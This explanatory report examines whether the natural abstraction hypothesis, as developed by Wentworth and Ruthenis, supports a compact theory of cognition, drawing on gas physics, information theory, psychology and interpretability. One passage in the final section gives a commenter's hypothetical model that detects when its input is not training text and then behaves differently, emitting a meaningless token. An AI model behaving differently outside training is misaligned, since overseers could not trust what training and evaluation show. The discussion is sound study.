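# Natural abstractions as grounds for expecting a compact theory of cognition

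## What the hypothesis says and what a compact theory would explain

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world has a limited stock of useful summaries, such as "tree", "wheel" or "temperature", and very different kinds of learners end up using roughly the same ones. Most later discussion starts from the version in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the interest in the hypothesis comes from the possibility that, if the world determines which concepts a learner forms, researchers could explain minds by studying the world.

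The question matters in practice because nobody chooses the concepts inside a modern AI system. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the data, and any concepts the network has form during this process. Finding those concepts afterwards is slow and has to be done separately for each network. If researchers could derive most of them from the environment the data came from, a short general theory might replace much of that work.

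### Abstraction, and the example of a gas

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some class of predictions and drops the rest. Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, gives the example of a street map of New York, which leaves out potholes, power lines and building fronts but still lets a reader work out distances and routes. Wentworth noticed that this definition is too loose, because anything counts as a summary of anything else if one picks the questions to suit the summary.

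The fix was to settle the questions beforehand and count only predictions about things "far away", meaning things that the system affects only through many noisy steps. Someone who types 4+3 into a computer and wants to know what will appear on the screen can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because noise in the chip erases everything about them except the numbers they stand for. Let X be the full state of a system, f(X) a summary of it, and Y anything far away. The summary is good enough when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail. "Far away" can also mean far in the future, as in the standard example of a gas in a sealed box.

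A simple model treats the gas as tiny hard balls that bounce off one another and off the walls without losing energy. An observer knows the direction of one ball to within a very small angle, Δθ. The ball travels a distance L before it meets another, and by then it is off course by about L × Δθ. It therefore strikes the second ball slightly off centre, and the second ball leaves with an error of roughly L/2R times the original one, where R is the radius of a ball. Each further collision multiplies the error by about the same factor, so after n collisions the error is about (L/2R)ⁿ × Δθ. If the balls are a hundred diameters apart, the factor is 100, and an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵ radians reaches a tenth of a radian after seven collisions. After the eighth, the forecast is useless. Measuring the initial direction a hundred times more precisely extends the forecast by only one collision.

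Small disturbances quickly change the paths of gas particles, both in simulations and in estimates for real air. In the simulated gas of *How does the evolution become irreversible?*, a university teaching page, calculating to 15 significant figures cannot keep the motion reversible for much more than two collisions per particle. Hammett, in *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, cites a textbook exercise in which the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to make the paths of air molecules completely different after about 60 collisions.

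A few quantities are exceptions to this. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, no ball leaves the box, and the box keeps its size. After a short time, an observer's best prediction of the molecules' speeds is therefore the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular speeds, calculated from the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, stressed that this is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), since all of them start with some uncertainty and the gas amplifies it.

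However, "after a short time" is imprecise. A sound wave in the box can outlast billions of collisions per molecule, and until it fades, an observer who knows its pitch and loudness predicts better than one who knows only the three totals. Which quantities belong in the summary therefore depends on how far ahead the observer is predicting.

### Putting numbers on information

The formal work on abstraction borrows a few terms from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before learning its value, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the most a two-sided coin can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none. The same measure applies to the gas. *CSW's Ideal Gas* (2017), an online simulation, displays entropy as the average information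 needed to state one particle's velocity.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A friend who watches a fair coin land and reports it truthfully supplies one bit. A friend who gets it wrong one time in ten supplies about 0.53 bits, and one who guesses supplies zero bits.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions. It is the average loss, in bits, from forecasting with one when the other is true. Treating the nine-in-ten coin as fair loses about 0.53 bits per toss. Treating a fair coin as the nine-in-ten coin loses about 0.74, so the direction of the comparison matters. For an abstraction, the natural comparison is between the forecast from full detail and the forecast from the summary. A divergence near zero means the summary has lost almost nothing that matters for the forecast.

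An *observable* is a quantity the learner can measure, such as the result of each toss. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that the learner's model uses to explain the observables, such as the coin's bias. A learner who has watched a thousand tosses has good reason to include a bias in its model. Temperature is a latent variable for someone who has only pressure readings from different patches of the wall. Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" concerns the conditions under which the environment determines such a variable.

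*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, an online post, turns the gas argument into arithmetic. Suppose a function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and a coin toss sets the output for each possible input. An observer who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a quadrillion, and almost exactly half of them give a 1. The observer typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Nearly every function with many inputs behaves like this, so quantities like total energy, which remain predictable when a few details are unknown, are rare. The laws of motion are not chosen at random, so the calculation proves nothing about real gases. It does show how little ignorance can ruin a typical prediction, and why the exceptions might be few enough to make a short list.

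### Wentworth's three sub-claims

The gas is an unusually simple system, and the hypothesis generalises from this single example in three ways. Wentworth separated them in 2021 and matched them with three kinds of experiment.

| Sub-claim | What it asserts | Kind of claim | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information relevant far away | Empirical | Simulate something realistic in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional |
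| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language | Empirical | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
| Convergence | A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries | More mathematical | Train a predictor or agent in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

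"Low-dimensional" means a few numbers are enough. A water bottle contains something like 10²⁴ molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation, as Wentworth remarked in the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

Abstractability is the least disputed of the three. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, calls some version of it uncontentious. Wentworth argues for it from the success of science. Countless things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Wentworth's slide summary, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does. That inference is reasonable, but the record is a biased sample, because the sciences grew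 up around systems that a dozen variables could describe and have had less success with others.

The argument depends more on convergence. Wentworth classed this claim as mathematical because he hoped for general theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions, though he expected that experiments would be needed to work out what the theorems should state. Convergence combines several claims, as Chan, Lang and Jenner showed with the example of a rotating gear. One learner might track the gear's speed and another its temperature. Both would draw on the same small set of summaries but share no concept. A third might track a weighted mixture of speed and temperature. Because the weights can vary smoothly, there would be infinitely many slightly different concepts and no reason for two learners to settle on the same one.

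Useful convergence therefore requires two further conditions. The items in the stock must be nearly separate, so that it includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures. A general-purpose learner must also be able to pick up any item when needed, as a person who has never seen snow gets the idea from one or two examples.

### What a compact theory would have to cover

In this report, a compact theory of cognition is a short set of general principles that predicts a learner's internal structure without a separate study of each learner. Because "cognition" is a broad term, such a theory might cover any of three things.

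A compact theory of cognition might cover the *concepts* a learner acquires. It would then predict that a system trained to forecast the behaviour of gases will come to represent temperature, without anyone first examining its internals. The natural abstraction hypothesis directly concerns this part of the theory.

A compact theory might cover the process of learning, including how fast a concept forms, how much data that takes, and how its formation depends on the network's size and design. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging for neural networks, and propose calling it learning mechanics. They want it to describe training, internal representations, final weights and performance in a single picture, mostly through coarse statistics, but they say explicitly that it should not describe everything.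 They add that if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, then people who study networks may ultimately be studying the data and the processes that generated it.

Or the theory might cover how a system uses concepts in planning. An engineer could know that a system represents a boiler's temperature without knowing when the system will open the valve or what it is trying to achieve by doing so. Wentworth also treats concepts as only part of the subject. In the AXRP interview, he compared intelligence, agency, optimization and world models to force, mass and acceleration in Newton's day, because researchers have to work out these ideas more or less together, checking each by its relation to the others.

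Whichever of these a theory covers, it is compact if its rule is short, even if the content is large. The *rule* specifies which features of an environment a learner will represent and how. The *content* is everything the learner ends up representing, which is bound to be enormous for a mind that knows about the real world. Wentworth accepts this, and in the AXRP interview he distinguished mathematical abstractions, such as information, from physical ones, such as "water bottle" or "sunglasses". A theory of abstraction plus some mathematics might be enough to derive the mathematical ones, but deriving the physical ones may still require a great deal of data about our particular world. The number of things a mind knows is therefore no objection to a compact theory, but it would be an objection if the rule needed a new set of special clauses for each new learner.

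The training of neural networks shows how far apart rule and content can lie. The basic update fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, L for its error on the data, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Each step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this update, or a refined version of it, many times on a large body of text produces networks that can translate and write programs.

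The same example also shows that a short rule is not enough for a compact theory, which must yield its predictions without running the whole training process. No one has been able to predict from the one-line rule alone what a large network will contain. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight at every step of training, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Some people doubt that a short rule exists at all. One commenter on *The Plan* objected that minds are very big in structure as well as in content, and that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy.

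### The inference in steps

The route from shared abstractions to a compact theory is longer than it looks. Laid out in full, it has six steps.

1. **Small summaries exist.** For most systems in the environment, a summary far smaller than the system holds the information that helps to predict things far away.
2. **The environment fixes them.** Which summary is best depends on the system and hardly at all on who is observing it, as with the energy, particle number and volume of a gas.
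3. **Learners converge on them.** Capable learners of many kinds find these summaries and use them, because accurate prediction depends on them.
4. **Their form is predictable too.** General principles also settle how a learner stores and combines the summaries, so that someone who knows the environment can predict internal structure before looking inside.
5. **The rule is short.** The principles that lead from environment to internal structure are few, and they require little information about the particular learner.
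6. **The rest of cognition follows.** Planning and goals either obey the same principles or add only a little to them.

Accepting all six steps gives a compact theory of cognition in the full sense, but accepting only the first five still gives a compact theory of concepts, which would be a substantial result.

The gas example supports steps 1 and 2 for one kind of system. It doesn't directly support step 3, because the physics determines what the best predictor would track, but not whether a given learner has any reason to predict gases, or enough data and computing power to do it well. Step 4 can fail even where step 3 holds. Two networks may both track temperature while one represents it in a single unit and the other spreads it across thousands, mixed with other quantities. Wentworth conceded much of this at the end of 2025. He wrote that the mathematics of natural latents reveals a lot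 about which information has to be passed around but much less about how to represent it, and that his group understands the problem less well when starting from minds than when starting from physical systems.

The list omits human-compatibility because the inference does not depend on it. If every capable learner except us converged on the same alien set of concepts, a short theory could still predict what was inside them, though people would find the theory harder to understand.

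## The case that shared abstractions make cognition theorizable

The idea that researchers can learn about a mind by studying its environment is decades older than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Psychologists have used it to explain how animals generalise from experience and how people forget, in some cases with exact formulas. Their results are good evidence that this approach can work, and they also show what a researcher has to know besides the environment.

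### Precedents in psychology

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter about an ant on a beach. The ant's path home is irregular and hard to describe because the ant knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the dunes and pebbles in its way. Simon attributed the path's complexity to the beach. A robot of the same size with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot climb, should leave a similar path, even though its parts have nothing in common with an ant's cells.

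Simon then proposed that people, too, are quite simple systems whose behaviour looks complex because their environment is complex. He limited the claim to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counted most of what a person remembers as part of the environment. On this view, the thousands of positions a chess master has memorised add nothing to the master's own complexity. Simon was in effect claiming that the rule is short, however much content it operates on. But in a neural network, the same weights hold both the remembered content and the machinery that uses it, and a researcher would have to separate the two before Simon's claim could help.

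The psychologist Roger Shepard turned the same idea into a formula. An animal that has learned something about one object has to decide whether the lesson applies to similar objects. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, reported that the probability of applying it falls exponentially with the distance d between the first object and the new one, and derived this from an assumption about the world. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries of the same kind will be poisonous too, and the kind covers a range of colours, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. The bird has to estimate how likely it is that a berry whose colour differs by d belongs to the same kind.

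Let s be the width of the range. The number of positions in which the range covers the first berry is proportional to s, and the number in which it covers both berries is proportional to s − d (or zero if s is smaller than d). If the bird knows nothing about widths except that they average 1/k, the assumption that adds the least information is that widths follow the density ke^(−ks). Averaging over all widths gives the probability that the second berry is poisonous:

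g(d) = ∫ₛ₌d^∞ (s − d) ke^(−ks) ds ÷ ∫ₛ₌₀^∞ s ke^(−ks) ds = e^(−kd)

A berry one average width away has about a 37% chance of being poisonous, and a berry two widths away has about a 14% chance. Shepard and Kannappan explained in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that the result depends surprisingly little on the assumption about widths. Any reasonable assumption gives a curve close to an exponential, and the one used here gives an exact exponential.

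The derivation doesn't refer to neurons, so the same curve should appear in very different animals. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* describes a test in which bees generalised from one rewarded location to others. Their responses followed the law both for distance from a landmark and for direction.

However, psychologists work out d from the subjects' own responses, not from a physical distance such as a difference in wavelength. They use a statistical method that places stimuli on a map so that those the subjects treat alike lie close together. Shepard and Kannappan treated the step from physical quantities to this map as a separate problem, which they supposed natural selection had largely solved. The law therefore predicts how a learner will use its sense of similarity once researchers have measured it, but not which things the learner will find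 similar. A compact theory of concepts would have to predict both.

John Anderson, another psychologist, developed a method called rational analysis, in which a researcher works out what an ideal system would do in a given environment and compares the answer with what people do. His best-known application concerns forgetting. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. Many psychologists expected forgetting to be exponential, like radioactive decay, with the same fraction lost every day. Ebbinghaus's data instead fit a power function:

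P = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

Here P is the percentage of effort saved and T is the delay in hours. Each doubling of the delay removes about 8% of the remaining savings, whether the delay grows from one hour to two or from two weeks to four.

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler looked to the environment to explain why some memories are more available than others. Suppose checking a memory takes effort C, finding the right one has value G, and a particular memory has probability p of being the one needed now. An efficient system would check memories from highest p to lowest and stop when pG falls below C. A memory's availability should then depend on how the probability of needing it changes over time. Anderson and Schooler estimated that probability from three records: words in the *New York Times*, words spoken to children, and the senders of the email Anderson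 received between 1985 and 1989. In these records, an item's chance of reappearing depended on how often and how recently it had appeared, and these relationships had the same form as those in human memory.

Anderson and Schooler's account also covered the spacing effect. After a long delay, people remember an item better if their two study sessions were far apart, even though the first session was then longer ago. Anderson and Schooler said that no existing theory of how memory works could explain the spacing effect together with the curves for forgetting and practice. Psychologists already knew the forgetting curve, so the account explained it rather than predicted it, but the newspaper counts could easily have come out differently.

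The analysis still required more than the statistical structure of the environment. In *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?*, Schooler and Anderson (1991) also listed the goals of memory and the computation needed to achieve them. The analysis also left open how the brain retrieves memories. Anderson and Schooler noted that it could fit a system that checked memories one at a time or one that checked them in parallel. Rational analysis can thus predict what a mind does without predicting its internal structure, and step 4 of the inference requires a prediction of that structure.

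### Two lines of research and a "grand theorem"

Wentworth's programme aims to understand the internal structure itself from two sides. In the *territory-first* line, researchers study physical systems to find which summaries are available to any observer, with the ideal gas as the model case. In the *mind-first* line, they study trained or evolved systems. They would train networks of several designs on data from the physical world, examine what the networks represent and how, and look for general laws that describe how patterns in the data end up in the network. Ideally, they could find these laws without knowing beforehand what the natural abstractions are, and then use trained networks to discover those abstractions.

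In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth hoped that the two lines of work would combine in a "grand theorem" that certain kinds of structure in a system under selection pressure, whether from evolution or training, tend to "sync up" with the natural abstractions in its environment. If brains and neural networks both line up with the same structures in the world, researchers could use those structures to translate between them. Wentworth also imagined a measuring device, the "pragmascope". Its user would train a network on some environment, find the internal structures the theorem identifies, and translate them into a list of what counts as a thing in that environment.

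An early experiment shows why Wentworth thinks studying the mind alone is not enough. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the way the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards food, and searched them for a simple probabilistic model, as if the bacterium were reasoning about its surroundings. The search was extremely unstable numerically, because such a model could be read into the equations in more than one way. Wentworth concluded that the definition of "containing a model" was missing some constraints. One candidate is that the variables in a real agent's model should correspond to things in its environment, and the grand theorem would have to specify that correspondence.

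Nobody has yet stated the theorem precisely. "Certain kinds of structure" and "sync up" are placeholders for definitions that researchers still have to find, and steps 3 to 5 of the inference all depend on them. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth listed what was missing on each side. The territory-first line has some proofs about which variables belong in a high-level description, but little can be learned from them about the laws that connect those variables. This is like knowing that pressure, volume and temperature matter for a gas without knowing the gas law. For the mind-first line, Wentworth expects to need singular learning theory, which links what a network learns to the geometry of the set of parameters that fit the data. He thinks the theory gives the right picture of learning but does not explain how a network represents its environment.

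One commenter objected that the basic version of singular learning theory describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the network's weights, whereas real training moves in small steps from its current setting. If a solution had 1,000 parts and was useless until all of them were in place, training would find it only by luck, after a number of steps exponential in the number of parts. If the parts were useful in groups of 50 or fewer, the number of steps would be exponential only in the group size. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but it suggests that the environment might favour a solution that training would never reach. If so, a theorem that predicts what real networks contain would have to account for the path of learning as well as the environment.

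### Choosing and discovering an ontology

An ontology is a way of dividing a subject into parts and categories. Wentworth's maxim is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He illustrates it with a company that splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and has them consult each other only about office space. The widget team considers using a giant resonator that would shake the whole building all day. Since the machine doesn't affect the allocation of office space, nobody checks with the team piling up rocks. The managers' division doesn't fit the task, and they could find a better one only by studying the task, not by decreeing it.

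Wentworth applies the maxim to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. Wentworth thinks they have picked the wrong unit, though another explanation is that the world is too intricate for any tidy set of concepts. They treat neurons, or directions in the space of activations, as the natural pieces because these are easy to measure. Someone who described a network as a decision tree might likewise need an enormous tree and wrongly conclude that the network was hopelessly complicated. He reads Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" similarly, as a record of researchers who programmed their own categories into AI and were outperformed by systems that discovered better ones.

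This warning is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because defenders can blame any untidy result on a bad choice of units. They therefore need examples in which someone found the right units and the complexity went away. Wentworth's mathematical example is mutual information. An engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio might require zero correlation between the signal and the secret. An adversary could still recover the secret from subtler statistics, but requiring zero mutual information rules out every such method. The example shows that people can sometimes find a definition that withstands determined attempts to get around it, though not that one exists for "tree".

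Wentworth also doesn't think the definitions have to be exact. If a measure is never wrong by more than ε, the option that scores best on it is at most 2ε worse than the best option. A measure causes serious trouble only when it fails badly in some situation, as in the story of the Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and so made tiny, useless ones. So a theory of concepts could be approximate, as long as its errors stayed small everywhere.

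Wentworth's main empirical example comes from biology. As a student, he told a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved systems, since organisms did not evolve to be understandable. He changed his mind largely because of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Cells contain proteins called transcription factors, which switch genes on and off, including the genes for other transcription factors. The networks that biologists have mapped do not look random, even though mutations can fairly easily make any transcription factor regulate any other. Alon's book describes a great deal of structure in them that people can understand. Wentworth sees a parallel in neural networks. Around 2014 most people assumed that these were inscrutable, until Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, produced pictures of what individual neurons respond to.

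The biological evidence suggests that blind optimisation does not always leave a mess. However, biologists found these patterns by looking inside cells, whereas a compact theory would have to predict them from the cell's surroundings. The record is also selective. Textbooks contain what people have managed to understand, so it is hard to tell from a book of understandable circuits how much of the cell is understandable. One commenter on the 2025 update similarly argued that no textbook has a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need an impossible number of arrows.

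### A mind smaller than its world

Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), draws a stronger conclusion than Wentworth. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), he argues that the structure of the world constrains how any general mind works.

The argument starts from the fact that a mind is part of its world and therefore cannot hold a complete copy of it. It must rely on compressed descriptions, which suffice only because the world abstracts well. A ball, for example, follows simple laws that make no reference to its particles. But the laws at one level reveal little about the laws at the next, just as someone who has mastered grammar still has to learn how plots work. A mind that must cope with whatever it meets next therefore has to be able to model any mathematical structure. Ruthenis concluded that there is only one way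 to be generally intelligent and that a system either has this ability or lacks it. He compared it to probability theory, whose rules follow from a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning, and to Turing-completeness, the property that allows a computing system to run any program.

The argument starts from a sound premise that if a mind copes with a world much larger than itself, the parts of the world it deals with must be compressible. But different minds could still compress the world differently. A bat and an angler, for example, can both catch food at the same lake using quite different summaries of it. The step to modelling "anything" also applies only to a mind that has to handle every environment, which most animals don't.

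The comparison with Turing-completeness counts against a compact theory of internal structure, because two systems can share a universal ability and have very little else in common. Rule 110, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to one small table, can in principle run any program that a laptop can, but someone who understood Rule 110 perfectly would still know almost nothing about how a laptop is built.

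Another objection to the comparison, from a critic in the comments, was that very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so if intelligence is similar, the neural networks of 1995 might already have crossed the threshold. The critic added that logic, strategy games and language had each once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, but engineers had managed without one. Ruthenis replied that without a threshold, animals would be more baffling than they are. Octopuses, for example, would often succeed by means people could not follow, whereas in practice, he argued, people can always work out what an animal is doing and why. "Always" is a strong claim, and people might easily overlook the exceptions.

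Ruthenis later tried to explain why the universe should abstract well. *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 4* (2025) argues that a history full of recurring large-scale patterns has a shorter description than one without them, so if simple universes are more likely, ours probably has such patterns. A commenter objected that simple laws and a simple starting state already generate the entire history, so describing the patterns too doesn't make the description shorter. Ruthenis tried several counter-arguments, then conceded the point and suggested a repair. Predicting further ahead requires more and more decimal places of the starting state, and describing later patterns might be a shorter way to specify those digits. The commenter replied that it would then be surprising for the fundamental laws to be so simple. Ruthenis had said from the start that he was not fully confident in the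 details, and that his main reason for believing that the universe abstracts well was that it appears to.

In 2023 Ruthenis also applied the idea of a sharp threshold to language models, which he held were below it. When a model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it correctly answers 2. Ruthenis explained this as filling in a ready-made template. In his view, training had built a vast tree of these templates, from "learn a variable's name" up to "do mathematics", and the model could not extend the tree by itself. As evidence, he cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models. He admitted that some of their outputs made him nervous and that he knew of no practical test to distinguish a very large tree from a weak general intelligence.

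*A Bear Case*, from March 2025, renewed the prediction. Ruthenis expected language models to remain useful tools, and he expected reports of AI innovating on its own to turn out misleading. He said the rest of his forecast might be invalid if AI solved mathematics, which he did not expect. That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to general intelligence, but gave them about a 20% chance of becoming transformative or catastrophic in some way. Scepticism about short timelines was common that year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts reversed course in early 2026 and suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

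AI has since solved some well-known open problems in mathematics, so the lack of breakthroughs that Ruthenis cited in 2023 no longer holds. His 2025 exception was for mathematics as a whole, and individual proofs do not settle whether it applies. A defender of the threshold could argue that newer systems have crossed it, or that mathematics does not require crossing it because proofs are easy to check. In either case, the threshold has little predictive value because nobody can say which side of it a system is on. These results do not refute the argument that a small mind needs a compressible world, since that argument does not rely on the threshold.

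### Cognition as the environment in reverse

In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, published in December 2023, Ruthenis made his most ambitious proposal. He suggested that every cognitive function might be the inverse of some function that the environment computes. If so, researchers could derive the parts of a mind from the world around it. When light reaches the eye, for example, the brain works backwards to the objects that reflected it. Someone reading a news article works further back, to the reporter and the events. A planner starts with a desired outcome and traces back through what would cause it until reaching an action the planner can take. The environment turns causes into effects, and in both perception and planning the mind tries to recover the causes.

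No mind can do this exactly. It would have to be at least as big as the universe, and it would face an infinite regress whenever it tried to model itself. Real minds need approximations, and a theory of abstraction would explain which ones work. Ruthenis therefore called abstraction the last major missing piece of agent foundations. Once that piece was found, the remaining work would be hard but well defined, and he imagined handing it to a large team of mathematicians and engineers. At the top of the post, he wrote that he did not know whether the framework was fake, probably wrong or a genuine insight.

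Perceiving and planning are less symmetric than they look. Ruthenis argued for the symmetry by treating a planner's preferences as a target probability distribution u, in which better outcomes have higher probability. Maximising expected utility then means choosing the distribution of outcomes p that minimises the cross-entropy −Σ p log u. Learning also minimises a cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, but there p is the true distribution and the learner chooses the belief q. A commenter pointed out that this kind of planning puts as much probability as possible on the outcome with the highest target probability. If the chance of rain is 60%, a forecaster does best to say 60%, but a diner whose target gives coffee 60% and tea 40% does best to order coffee every time. A theorem about perception therefore does not automatically hold for planning.

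The word "inverse" also leaves some choices unspecified. Many different scenes can produce the same image on the retina, so a brain needs prior assumptions to choose among them. Other functions have a single inverse that would take far too much computation to find. A commenter gave the example of cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to run forwards and impractical to reverse without a secret key, and Ruthenis agreed that the problem was related. The commenter later added that a rough inverse with frequent corrections is usually enough, and that animals survive partly by avoiding situations in which they would need to do the impossible. This is plausible, but it means that the functions a mind inverts, and how well it inverts them, depend partly on its goals and available computation, the same two factors Schooler and Anderson needed to explain memory.

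Wentworth's own list of problems suggests that more theory would be needed even after abstraction is understood. The 2023 version of *The Plan* lists several subjects to tackle after the grand theorem, including a general account of things that copy themselves and a theory of corrigibility, meaning an AI system's acceptance of correction.

In the same December 2023 post, Ruthenis expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025 and set 2030 as a rough deadline for a robust solution to alignment. In September 2025, in *Research Agenda*, he described himself as "pretty satisfied" with progress, but he no longer thought researchers were on track to solve the full alignment problem in time. His new goal was to build a powerful world model that people could read like computer code, with no agent attached, and use it to find an alternative to solving the full problem. He proposed compressing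 a large and varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language such as Python. The shortest description contains shared information only once, so Ruthenis expected its parts to be the world's natural abstractions.

He divided the task into three problems and judged that only one of them, learning an abstraction from many samples of the variables it summarises, had a well-developed theory. He had an idea but no mathematics for recognising a known abstraction in a new place. A glider in Conway's Game of Life shows the difficulty, because it is a pattern that moves across a grid of cells and so never summarises any fixed set of them. He confirmed in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* that he had barely started on the remaining problem, how to sort raw data into suitable samples.

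By his own account, Ruthenis had a plan and part of a theory three months before the date he gave for solid results. He described a circular problem in the unsolved part. A system needs many samples of the same structure to learn an abstraction, but it already needs some abstractions to recognise that the samples share a structure. Every infant gets past this problem somehow, and a theory that starts with samples already sorted does not explain how.

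## The case that cognition stays complicated even with shared abstractions

Someone can accept that the environment determines which summaries are good, and that capable learners converge on them, and still expect no compact theory of cognition. The shared concepts might be too numerous and irregular to describe briefly. Or a short theory might explain how minds learn but little about what a particular mind contains.

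### Contents as large as the world

In March 2023, a writer on an online forum altered a scene in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. In the original, Caesar's wife begs him to stay at home after a bad dream, but a friend persuades him to go to the Senate, where he is murdered. In the altered version, he decides to stay. The writer asked how anyone could predict how GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that week, would continue the story. Caesar might live and the Republic endure, or the assassins might reach him some other way. Knowledge of Shakespeare's plays, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Republic helps with this prediction, while knowledge of how transformers work (the type of network GPT-4 is) does not. Likewise, to predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero, it is better to study chess than the program's search algorithm.

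The writer reasoned that training pushes a model's predictions towards the distribution that produced its text. If a model matched that distribution perfectly, every fact about its output would be a fact about the text. This makes the hypothesis a reason to doubt that a compact theory is possible, because the more completely an environment determines a mind, the more of the environment a full description of the mind has to include. GPT-4's environment covered nearly everything people have written about. One commenter estimated that a person could read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the 100 hours it might take to understand transformers properly, which is 0.0002% of the training data of GPT-3, an earlier model.

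Reading even a tiny sample of a model's training text seems to be useful. An interpretability researcher reported that reading training text had helped prevent mistakes. For example, the Eiffel Tower matters little for predicting ordinary web text, and small models do better on facts about American football, which come up more often. A researcher who saw only that the smaller versions of GPT-2 can't complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" might wrongly conclude that small models don't learn facts.

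However, the argument works best for a single prompt. The writer agreed that the architecture is the best thing to study for behaviour across all prompts. Some behaviour also doesn't come from the subject matter. Language models of that period were bad at rhymes and puns because they received text in multi-letter chunks that hide how words are spelled and sound. Studying poetry would not have revealed this. Companies also train their models further on human ratings, which changes how the models respond.

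Another commenter showed that a model with low training error can still behave in surprising ways. Suppose a model estimates the probability that the text it is reading comes from its training data, and almost always predicts the meaningless token "Xf" when that probability is below one in 100,000. The rule would add 6.6 bits of error each time it applied to real training text, but this would happen so rarely that the average training error would hardly change. The model might still print "Xf" constantly once people started using it, and knowing facts about the world, such as facts about Rome, would not reveal the rule.

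Asking a historian can help predict what a model will write about Rome, but it doesn't explain how the model's weights store information about Rome. A short rule is compatible with an enormous amount of content, but that content limits what a compact theory could do alone. Anyone using the theory would also need a description of the environment, which for a general-purpose model would have to cover as much as an encyclopaedia.

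*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), based this view on the history of AI. Chess programs built on human knowledge of the game lost out to the massive search that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an endlessly complex outside world. He argued that they should build in only the general methods, search and learning, that can discover such things.

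Wentworth, who blames the early failures on badly chosen categories, argues instead in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that learning systems found natural categories, but in a form people could not see, and that the next task is to make them visible. He thinks this reading fits Sutton's essay better than the popular summary that brute force beats clever design does.

Wentworth is right that Sutton's examples concern knowledge that people built in by hand. But Sutton also says that the contents of minds have no simple description, and Wentworth disagrees. The history doesn't settle this disagreement, because a program can lose to a learning system when its programmers described chess badly, even if a good short description exists. Sutton's account of computer vision includes a partial exception, since he notes that modern networks still build in convolution, which applies the same operation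 at every position in an image. Engineers found this symmetry of the outside world worth programming by hand.

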